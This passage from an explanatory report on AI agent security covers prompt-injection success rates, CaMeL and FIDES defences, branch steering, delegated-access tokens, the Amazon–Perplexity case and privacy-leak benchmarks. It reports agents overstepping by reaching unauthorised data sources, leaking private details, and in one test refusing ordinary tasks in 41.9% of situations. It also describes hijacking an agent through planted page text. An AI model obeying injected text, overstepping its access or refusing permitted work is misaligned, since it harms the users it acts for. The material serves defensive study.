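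OpenAI's figures come from different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol when they came in the user's own message. Instructions hidden in content that the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another version of the model. But Luna did worse than Sol in the contest attacks in Anthropic's card, where an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna and 20.0% against Sol. A buyer therefore shouldn't choose a model based on one such test, or compare one company's percentage with another's. Both companies have since released newer models.

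University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent reveal data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Browsers have kept sites from reading one another's data since 1995, but an agent that can open both the review page and Maya's mailbox can carry text between them. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, and that Claude's Chrome extension was among the targets. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider.

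### Why a low rate can still be too high

Say Maya's agent reads 5,000 pages a year, one page in 1,000 contains an attack, and each attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, the rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5. The agent meets five attacks a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵ ≈ 1%

Maya might accept that risk, but a provider with a million such customers should expect about 10,000 successful attacks a year. This estimate rises or falls with the share of hostile pages, which is a guess.

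An attacker can also plant one text on a page that 10,000 agents will read. At the same success rate, this hijacks 20 of them on average. That average doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but independence matters when an attacker keeps trying against one agent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after about 25. Apparently attacks succeed quickly in some situations but almost never in others, even after many attempts.

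A 1% annual risk is more serious than it may sound beside an agent that gets one booking in ten wrong. Ordinary mistakes happen at random and most do little harm, whereas an attacker chooses what goes wrong and repeats whatever works. When an earlier model's rate was near 1%, Anthropic wrote that this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

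### Fixing the plan before reading anything

If training and filters will always let some attacks through, the program has to limit what those attacks can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a family of designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees, so each of its patterns makes the agent less general by restricting what it can do.

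CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs a plan line by line. The planner is a model that receives Maya's request and a list of tools, but never a web page, an email or a tool's result. Before the agent reads anything, the planner writes the whole plan as a short program:

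```
days    = free_days(calendar, conference week)
fares   = search_flights(conference city, days)
reviews = read_page(review site)
choice  = reader("Pick the best-reviewed fare up to $600", fares, reviews)
pay(choice.airline, choice.total)
```

The interpreter then carries it out. It reads Maya's calendar and stores her free days under the name `days`, with a label that records where the value came from and who may receive it. It sends those days to the flight search. A rule allows it to send travel dates there, but not other calendar entries. The fares and reviews that come back are from strangers, and their labels record that source.

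In the fourth line, the interpreter passes the fares and reviews to the reader, a second model that has no tools. The planted line may well deceive the reader into choosing the $595 premium fare. But the reader can only return a value, which the interpreter stores as `choice` and labels as derived from the fares and the reviews. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains in its summary of CaMeL that an injection that reaches this model can't send instructions back to the planner, and can only change what a variable contains.

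Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules, which in CaMeL are small Python functions. The rule for `pay` can use both Maya's spending limit and the labels, for example by requiring her approval whenever the choice depends on a stranger's text. If someone writes a review with instructions to send them her calendar, nothing happens, because no line of the plan sends the calendar anywhere. However, praise for the wrong airline in a review can still cost her $165. A better plan would leave out the reviews and use ordinary code to pick the cheapest fare.

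The guarantee fails if untrusted text gets into a model's instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) documents such a case in a system of several cooperating agents, where one agent's plan copied the text of a web page into the instructions it gave another agent.

### Labels, and what they cost

Labels of this kind come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks where data has come from and where it may go. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES around them. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and

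readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Only Maya may read her calendar, but both she and the airline may read her name. A message that contains her name and information from her calendar may therefore go only to Maya, and the program blocks any attempt to send it to the airline. A second rule permits a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.

CaMeL writes the whole plan in advance, whereas FIDES plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results from its planner. The planner receives the name of a stored value, such as `reviews_0`, and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. If the next step depends on the contents, such as whether a fare includes a bag, the planner can query a separate model that has no tools and restrict its answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but a yes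 or no is too short to contain an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The completion rates below are averages over the benchmark's four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% | 72% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% | 39% |
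| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% | 52% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The checks stop the attacks, but they also halve an ordinary agent's usefulness, because it does almost everything after reading untrusted text. FIDES recovers some of this loss by keeping that text away from the planner. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

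The zeros depend on two choices by Costa and colleagues. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. They dismissed these after reading the records, for example because the rules allowed the action. They also labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but outside a benchmark nobody has a list of the places where attackers will write.

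### Agents that use a browser

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that a tool's name reveals what it does. An agent that works through a screen has no `pay` tool. It clicks at coordinates, and the same click can accept a cookie notice or buy a ticket. It also normally looks at the screen before every step, which the planner must not do.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) found that most of what happens on a screen is predictable enough to plan for. The paper's planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice, a login page or a failed click. As the program runs, a separate model checks the screen to see whether the expected condition holds, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. Plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

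On the first attempt, the protected version solved only 31 (28%) of the 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The 57% in the paper's abstract is pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The method also nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed. A version based on FIDES multiplied that amount by about 30 because it sends the planner the full history at every step.

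In return, a page can't add an action that the planner didn't write. But misleading content on the page can still make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement disguised as an ordinary notice led the agent to another website. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, and attacks got past both. They left out CaMeL's label checks, which are hard to apply to bare clicks. A browser agent with a proper payment tool could use those checks, so it might do better. Maya could also read the plan before it runs.

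### When the user wants the agent to follow a page

Whether a design can protect a task depends on whether the agent can choose its steps without reading untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions solves it whatever the data is. "Send my three latest emails to my colleague" is data-independent. So is "summarise them and send her the summary", since a model without tools can write the summary. Maya's booking is close to this, because the agent searches, compares and pays regardless of what the fare pages contain.

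In a data-dependent task, what the agent reads determines what it should do. Such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its workplace chat tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to pay a bill. The label checks block most of these, as they should, because a genuine bill and a forged one reach the agent in the same way.

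Some of these tasks become safe enough if the user can list the possible actions beforehand. For "check my mail and add any meeting requests to my calendar", a model without tools can check for a request and extract its date, and the plan already includes the step of adding the meeting to the calendar. A hostile email could then put a false meeting in the calendar but couldn't forward Maya's mail.

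That doesn't work if Maya tells her agent to do whatever the conference organisers' email asks. She can't list the actions in advance because she hasn't read the email, and the task itself is to follow a stranger's instructions. The agent can show her each payment or message before sending it, but that brings back the prompts that people stop reading. Even a well-protected agent can return false information, because an email can corrupt the agent's summary of it without triggering any action, and label checks won't detect this.

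Knowing that the organisers wrote the email would help most. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which Costa and colleagues mention as a possible reason to trust the address. But an authentic address does not show that its owner is allowed to tell Maya's agent what to pay.

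## Proving whom the agent acts for

The airline has a similar problem when Maya's agent asks to book a seat in her name. It must decide whether she authorised the request. It needs to know whether the sender is a person or an agent and, if it is an agent, which one, whom it acts for and what it may do.

South and colleagues use three terms for this. *Authentication* confirms the identity of the agent or of Maya. *Authorisation* determines which actions the holder of that identity may take and which data it may use. *Auditability* means everyone involved can later check that nobody has altered the records.

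Maya could give the agent her password for the airline's website. The airline couldn't then tell whether Maya, her agent or a thief had logged in, and it would let any of them do whatever her account allows, such as spending her air miles or changing her passport details. To stop the agent, Maya would have to change the password, which would also lock out every other program that uses it.

When an agent logs in with a customer's password, hiding the password from the model solves only part of the problem. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse, a personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". If that is right, a hostile page can't trick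 the model into revealing a password, but a service that receives the password still can't distinguish the agent from the customer or give the agent fewer powers than the customer has.

### How delegated access works

OAuth 2.0 is a protocol that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. If Maya's airline supports it, the process looks like this:

1. The agent's program sends Maya's browser to the airline with a list of the permissions it wants, such as seeing her bookings and making new ones.
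2. Maya logs in on the airline's own page, so the agent's provider never receives her password.
3. The airline shows her the list, and she approves it.
4. The airline sends her browser back to the provider with a one-time code, which the provider exchanges for an access token. The token represents the permissions that Maya approved.
5. The program attaches the token to each request. The airline checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers the requested action.
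6. When the token expires, the program can obtain a new one without Maya, if she has allowed this.

Maya can later withdraw access on the airline's website without changing her password. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with an identity token, a signed statement about who has logged in. The company that issues the token, such as Google, is called the OpenID provider and lets Maya use one login for many services.

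With these tokens, the airline knows whose account the request concerns and which company's program sent it. It may not know that a language model chose the action. It also doesn't know that Maya wanted one flight for at most $600, because a permission such as "make bookings" usually covers every booking.

South and colleagues propose two further tokens to fill these gaps. An agent identity token describes the agent, and Maya registers the agent with her OpenID provider so that services can look it up there. A delegation token, which is one kind of delegation credential, records what she has authorised the agent to do. For her trip, it might contain:

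```
user:         hash of Maya's identity token
agent:        hash of the agent's identity token
permission:   book one return flight to the conference
limit:        $600 in total
expires:      Friday at 18:00
revocation:   address where a service can check that this is still valid
signature:    made with Maya's key
```

A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data changes the code. The two hashes tie the credential to one user and one agent, so a different agent can't use it.

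The agent's identity token can also list what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the whole patient file, including a specialist's video that it can't process, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that the agent did not use all the information. An identity token listing this limitation would have let the portal prompt a person to watch the video.

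### One request, from the airline's side

Suppose the agent now asks to book the $430 flight and attaches all three tokens. The airline makes these checks before it accepts:

| What the airline checks | What it learns | What it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenID provider's signature on Maya's identity token | The OpenID provider vouches for her login | A token that someone made up in her name |
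| The agent's identity token, and whether the sender holds the matching key | Which registered agent sent the request | A request from a thief who copied the tokens but not the key |
| Maya's signature on the delegation token, and the two hashes | Maya authorised this agent | A permission that she gave to a different agent |
| The permission and the limit | The $430 flight is within scope | A $640 flight, or a change to her passport details |
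| The expiry time and the revocation address | The permission still applies | A request made after Maya withdrew it |

The airline then stores the tokens with the booking. If Maya disputes the purchase, she and the airline can check a signed record of the permission instead of relying on the agent's summary.

These checks limit the damage from prompt injection, since the airline would refuse a hijacked agent that asked for her stored passport number. But neither the checks nor her spending limit would block the $595 fare from the planted review.

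They also depend on who controls Maya's key. Few people manage a signing key themselves, so the agent's provider might keep it for her. The provider could then sign a permission she never saw, and the airline couldn't tell. A signature from a key on her phone that works only with her fingerprint would be stronger evidence.

Maya can revoke the permission at her OpenID provider, which then marks it as invalid at the revocation address. An airline that checks this address on every request will refuse the next one, but an airline that checks only the expiry time will accept the token until Friday evening. A permission for one errand should therefore last hours, not months. Revocation also can't cancel a ticket that the agent has already bought.

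Frequent checks reduce privacy. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID provider can see which services an agent visits and build a profile of its user. Their design can also require a separate login for each service, much like setting up a new email program. The proposal builds on established protocols, but its new tokens are not part of OAuth or OpenID Connect.

### Signed requests

Signed requests are simpler if the airline only wants to know which company's agent is visiting. Browsers and other programs already send a line of text that describes them, called the user-agent string, but any program can send any string. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that requests from OpenAI's agent can carry a string that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser's.

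A digital signature is much harder to fake. OpenAI keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can verify it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, each request from ChatGPT's cloud browser has three extra lines. `Signature-Agent` contains the address chatgpt.com, `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, and `Signature` contains the signature itself.

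Web Bot Auth takes its signing method from HTTP Message Signatures, a general web standard, and applies it to automated visitors. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the `Signature-Agent` line and a fixed address on the agent's site where services can find its public keys.

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the lines from one such request, which ChatGPT agent had signed in August 2025. The signature covered the website's name, the type of request, the path of the page and the `Signature-Agent` line. It expired after an hour and included a random value, which lets a website reject a copy of a request it has already received. To verify the signature, the website fetches the public key, puts the signed parts together in the order used for signing and checks the signature against them. SeatGeek, which sells event tickets,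 built this check and describes several ways to get it wrong, such as assuming that the parts come in the same order in every request.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with OpenAI's private key, but the signed parts in Willison's example didn't identify a user or a permission. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* accordingly lists the agent as verified but classes its access as "intermediary", which means end users can control it. The signature in Willison's example also didn't cover the request body, which would normally hold the contents of a booking form, so it couldn't later prove which flight an agent had ordered.

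A signature also doesn't show that a request is harmless. If a hostile page hijacks Maya's agent, the provider's program will sign the agent's requests as usual. In *WebAgents*, Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026) describe the reverse case, in which a website supplies signed instructions for a visitor's agent to run. One of their examples is a fictional airline that publishes a package for searching and booking its flights. They point out that a valid signature ties the package to a key but doesn't establish that the signer is trusted or the instructions are safe. The user's software therefore keeps its own list of accepted signers, and the user decides which tools and data the package may use.

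In tests with two other packages, for planning meetings and reviewing literature, the software blocked all 716 violations the researchers had introduced and accepted all 295 legitimate runs. The researchers designed both the software and the violations, and they acknowledge that a malicious instruction can still misuse a tool the user has approved.

### Identifying people and finding their agents

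Maya's agent must also make sure it is talking to the real airline. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that sends claims to an insurer's agent. Unless each verifies the other, an impostor could submit false claims, or the insurer could reject genuine ones out of caution.

In Wright's prototype, agents find one another through WebIDs, the web addresses that lead to their principals' profiles. Anyone can copy a WebID into a message, so including one doesn't prove whom an agent acts for. Nigel's agent also has to show that Nigel controls the address, for instance through a login service listed in his profile. This is easier for the airline, because an address on its own website already shows that the airline published the profile.

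A verifiable credential works more like a membership card. An issuer signs a statement about someone, who keeps it and shows it when needed. Maya's university could issue one that confirms her position, and she could use it to get an academic fare. Some forms allow selective disclosure, so she could prove that she works there without revealing her date of birth or staff number. The airline can check the issuer's signature directly, so no central login company has to take part in each transaction.

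WebIDs are better for finding an agent, and verifiable credentials are better for proving a particular fact about its principal. They can be used together. A WebID profile can lead Maya's agent to the airline's agent, which would then present a credential from an aviation authority confirming that the airline has a licence. Maya's agent would still need to decide whether to trust that authority. South and colleagues also expect verifiable credentials to be combined with OpenID Connect, because OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking access.

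### Sub-agents, companies and anonymous users

Maya's agent might hand part of its work to another agent that specialises in finding cheap fares. That agent should not gain any authority that hers lacks. If a permission passes through n agents, the airline should allow only what every link allows:

final scope = scope₁ ∩ scope₂ ∩ … ∩ scopeₙ

If Maya lets her agent spend $600 and the agent gives a specialist a $450 limit, the specialist can spend at most $450. But limits on each agent do not limit the total. If her agent hires three specialists and gives each a $450 limit, they could spend $1,350 without any exceeding its limit. Either one program has to track their total spending, or only one agent should be able to pay. The airline must also check whether any permission in the chain from Maya to the specialist has been revoked, because otherwise a specialist could keep spending after Maya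 has withdrawn her agent's permission.

The receiving agent may also interpret its limits differently. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes in plain English what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with its precise interpretation, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one set of transactions. The user or the first agent approves this interpretation, and both sides keep a record.

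For a company, the chain starts with the company. A flour wholesaler needs evidence that the bakery exists, that the bakery lets this employee place orders, and that she has authorised the agent. If the employee leaves, the bakery can revoke her permission, and her agent's permission should end with it. The $2,000 monthly limit is harder to enforce this way. The bakery buys from three wholesalers, and none of them can see its orders from the other two, so its own policy engine has to add them up. (If an order exceeds the limit anyway, whether it binds the bakery is a legal question about the employee's authority and how it appeared to the wholesaler.)

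A user who wants to stay anonymous should not have to answer all four questions. To show Maya its fares, the airline may need only some assurance that her agent won't overload the site. Her agent could use a pseudonymous key that identifies it on later visits but isn't linked to her name. A different key for each service would keep the services from comparing their records. For sites that want evidence of a real person behind each agent, South and colleagues suggest personhood credentials, which confirm that the user is human without revealing who she is.

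Signed requests can protect or reduce anonymity, depending on who signs. ChatGPT's signature is the same for all its users, so it reveals little about any one of them. If Maya runs her own agent and signs with her own key, websites can use that key to track her across the web, as they can with a cookie. She also has to identify herself when she buys the ticket, because the airline must know who is flying.

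### What is standard and what is still a draft

The older protocols are established and in everyday use. Most of the parts made specifically for agents were still drafts in late 2026.

| Specification | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 (IETF) and OpenID Connect (OpenID Foundation) | Limited access and login | Adopted standards in wide use |
| HTTP Message Signatures (IETF) | Signing web requests | Standard since February 2024 |
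| Web Bot Auth (IETF) | Finding the key of an automated visitor | Working-group draft, already in use |
| Signature Agent Card (IETF) | Describing the agent that signs | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Verifiable credentials (W3C) | Signed statements about people and organisations | Adopted standard |
| WebID (W3C community group) | Addresses for people and organisations | Draft |
| Delegation tokens of South and colleagues | Showing what a user has authorised an agent to do | Research proposal |

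A working group adopted the Web Bot Auth protocol on 1 September 2026 (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). The protocol's text can still change, but OpenAI, Cloudflare and SeatGeek already use it. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is at an earlier stage. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit. Another proposal, Signature-Key, would let agents sign with pseudonymous or delegated keys. Pauly (2026) asked the IETF's web protocol group in February whether it should adopt that proposal.

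Other bodies have mostly described the problem so far. An OpenID Foundation white paper of October 2025 found that existing protocols suit agents within one organisation but leave gaps when agents pass work between organisations. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. The paper invites comments on a possible demonstration project but does not set a standard.

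So the airline can already verify that a request comes from ChatGPT, and OAuth lets it give an agent limited access to Maya's account. No adopted standard yet lets the airline verify that she wanted one return flight for at most $600 and that her agent may pass this task to another agent.

### Whether a service may refuse an authorised agent

Even if the airline knows that Maya authorised the agent, it may not want to deal with agents at all. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site. Amazon alleged that the assistant entered accounts without identifying itself, so that Amazon couldn't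 distinguish it from a person, and that Perplexity refused to stop.

Amazon argues that a business may choose its intermediaries. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and accept that a restaurant or airline may decline to take part. Amazon also says that agents create security risks and bypass the personalised parts of its shop. Perplexity replies that customers have a right to choose their own tools. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, which agents "don't have eyeballs" to see (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

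The comparison with delivery apps only partly supports Amazon's argument. A delivery app lists a restaurant's meals in its own shop, whereas Comet's user buys from Amazon with her own account, as she would with any browser. But unlike an ordinary browser, Comet can choose the product, and a shop that can't recognise agents can't set different limits for them or investigate their mistakes.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon customers' accounts. She found that Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order within days and overturned it on 4 August.

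According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court held that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The law applies to a person who accesses a computer, so the court treated the user, not Perplexity, as having accessed Amazon, through her own computer. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, had made this argument to the court. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

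The decision does not give users a general right to send agents. The court limited it to the meaning of "access" and the facts before it, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Because the reasoning relied on users' own computers, it may not protect an agent that runs on its provider's servers, as ChatGPT agent does. In McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, a law teacher, asks whether Amazon could sue the users instead.

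After the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge cut parts of the complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The courts have not yet decided whether Amazon's terms can keep out an agent that a customer has authorised.

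Amazon can block agents by technical means. It began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the terms they had accepted.

Goldman sees good reasons on both sides. Services must be able to keep out hostile traffic, but they will probably claim more control than they need. If every site's own rules about software are binding, people could break a contract just by browsing with the wrong tool.

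Requiring agents to identify themselves is easier to defend than letting services refuse all agents. Identification is a small burden on the user, and it lets a service limit an agent's speed or block it if it causes harm. South and colleagues suggest that a site could direct agents to an interface built for them while blocking mass copying of its pages. But a service that can recognise agents can also exclude them, including those that merely skip its advertising. As long as exclusion is likely, agent providers have a reason to make their agents look like human visitors.

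## Controlling what the agent reveals

Suppose the airline does accept Maya's agent. The agent must now give the airline some information, but it has far more than the airline should see. Maya's calendar shows the clinic appointment on Wednesday and that she can fly on Thursday, and the airline needs only the flight date. If the booking form has a box for special requests, the agent might explain the date by writing that Maya can't fly earlier because of the clinic appointment. This can happen without an attacker, although attackers can also steal such data by injecting instructions.

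An agent without access to the calendar couldn't leak the appointment, but it might book a flight that clashes with it. A useful agent has to read things that most recipients shouldn't see and choose what to pass on.

### What makes a disclosure proper

Marking the appointment as secret would not work, because the agent may have to discuss it with the clinic. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, and five elements describe it. Here are two disclosures of the same calendar entry:

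| Element | Proper | Improper |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maya's agent | Maya's agent |
| Recipient | The clinic | The airline |
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
| Type of information | Her appointment on Wednesday | Her appointment on Wednesday |
| Conditions of the flow | She asked to move the appointment, and the clinic keeps it confidential | She asked for a flight, and the airline may keep the information and use it |

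Changing any one element can reverse the judgement. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that helps John write to his manager and finds in his calendar that he is talking to other employers. The agent shouldn't mention this, but it could if the information came from the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended.

### How often agents reveal too much

Shao and colleagues turned 493 situations like John's into tasks. Each model received the record of an agent's work up to the last step and had to write the final message. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked private information in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%. GPT-4 did well when asked directly whether such a disclosure was acceptable, so a model may be able to identify an improper disclosure and still make it.

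In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) had agents carry out 246 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and a site for software developers. Leakage ranged from 12% to 46%. In one task, the agent had to read a chat and then approve a colleague's code, but its public comment also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence.

Current models still leak information they shouldn't reveal. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and scaffold on 936 tasks in simulated email, calendars and other applications. The table shows five of these combinations.

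| Model and scaffold | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect. Guo and colleagues reworded the requests to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a "self-contained" briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information. The figures are better for comparing agents than for predicting how often they will leak, and they don't show that leakage has risen since 2024.

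The agents protected information that looks like a secret better than information that doesn't. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Some people would welcome some of this sharing, and a human reviewer who checked a sample of the tasks thought hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences. Agents were also more careful with medical records, but an appointment in Maya's calendar may appear only as "Dr Osei, 10:30", which looks like ordinary scheduling. Agents leaked more from the calendar than from any other application.

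In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) ran a similar stress test with 15 agents and 117 situations, and 12 of the agents leaked information in more than half of the situations. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send Nora a quick update on what remained. The agent sent her all 12 items, including those about the vet, the plumber and an outside business contact. The request was ambiguous, but the agent could have resolved that by asking the user what to include.

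An agent can also avoid leaks by doing less. In Goel and Gurevych's situations, GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% but refused to act in 41.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared everything necessary in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, likewise found that models which passed on more of the necessary information tended to leak more. The trade-off is not fixed, however, as Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything necessary in 81.2% of Goel and Gurevych's situations and leaked in only 13.7%. It did worse when it had to operate the applications itself, leaking in six of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other result.

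### Choosing the minimum data

The first chance to prevent a leak comes when the agent fetches data. Data minimisation, a principle of EU data protection law, means using only the personal data that a purpose requires. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what ten agents fetched in 1,182 cases with no attacker. The agents, built mostly on models from 2024 and 2025, took sensitive data they didn't need in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. Some requested a patient's whole record when the task needed only two laboratory results, although the tool accepted narrower requests. Agents that completed more tasks tended to fetch more data, and instructing agents to take less helped only a little.

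Making the tool itself narrower is safer. If a calendar tool returns only free days, which ordinary code can work out, the clinic never appears in the model's text. Wright's prototype selects whole sets of data, such as Jun's calendar, though Nigel's agent needs only her free hours to propose a meeting.

Sometimes the agent can avoid sending even that much. Maya's agent could request every fare for the week and do the comparison with her calendar itself, so the airline would learn only which flight she buys. Bonatti and colleagues describe a similar case between friends. Sam is cooking for Jane, so his agent sends hers a list of recipes, and Jane's agent suggests dropping those with coriander. Sam's agent gets a useful answer without receiving Jane's whole food profile. This works when there are few enough options to send, but the airline still needs Maya's name to issue a ticket.

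### Separating the data from the conversation

A fixed tool can't cover every task, so sometimes a model has to choose the data. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, divide the work between two models:

1. Maya describes the task.
2. The first model, the minimiser, reads her description and all her data, but nothing from the airline. It selects the items that the task needs.
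3. The program gives only those items to the second model, which talks to the airline.
4. If the airline requests anything else, the second model doesn't have it. The program can pass the request to Maya, who decides whether to release the item.

In symbols,

reply = A(q, t, M(t, U))

where U is all of Maya's data, t is the task, q is the airline's question, M is the minimiser and A is the model that talks to the airline. Because q never enters M, no wording of the question can change what M releases. The most that a dishonest airline can extract is M(t, U).

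Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with 20 invented people, each described by 26 facts, and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. An outsider requested one fact at a time, either plainly or with a pretext, such as a claim that only the user's age could stop an alien invasion. On the easier tasks, a single Gemini Ultra model withheld 94.4% of private facts from plain questions but only 45.2% when the outsider used a pretext. With the two-model design, the figures were 97.2% and 96.7%. The design therefore helps mainly against manipulation, but with it the agent also supplied fewer of the necessary facts in reply to plain questions (88.7%, down from 98.9%). The study used 2024 models, and a newer minimiser might select facts more accurately.

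The minimiser also needs a clear task. On the full set of tasks, the agent withheld 96.8% of private facts when given the exact task, but only 68.6% when given just the general area, such as health. "Book a return flight to the conference" is therefore a safer request than "sort out my trip".

The separation has to be enforced technically. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that agents that lack information turn to sources they aren't authorised to use if they can still reach them, and that instructions to use as little as possible only partly reduce the leaks. If the second model has a tool that opens Maya's mailbox, it can bypass the minimiser.

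### Checking what goes out

The program can also check each message before it is sent. Ordinary code can find Maya's passport number in a message, but it will miss "she has to see a doctor first". A second language model can catch that sentence, but it may delete too much. Goel and Gurevych put such a filter behind three agents. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of situations, but the share of situations in which the agent passed on everything necessary also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it couldn't identify which details the recipient needed.

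Changing how the agents wrote the messages gave better results. When an agent first had to name the recipient and state what would be appropriate for that person, it passed on everything necessary in 86.3% of situations. This instruction and two others cut leakage to between 12.5% and 15.4%, slightly above the filter's rate. These results come from three models on one stress test, and an instruction can't guarantee that an agent won't leak information. But they suggest that many leaks happen because agents don't consider the recipient, and that those leaks can be prevented without making the agents less useful.

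The confidentiality labels in FIDES are a stricter check because they depend on where the data came from rather than how it is worded. They would block the sentence about the doctor, but they would also block Maya's free dates unless a written rule allows their release.

### Terms that travel with the data

Once the agent has chosen what to send, it can attach conditions. For Maya's booking, they might look like this in simplified form:

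```
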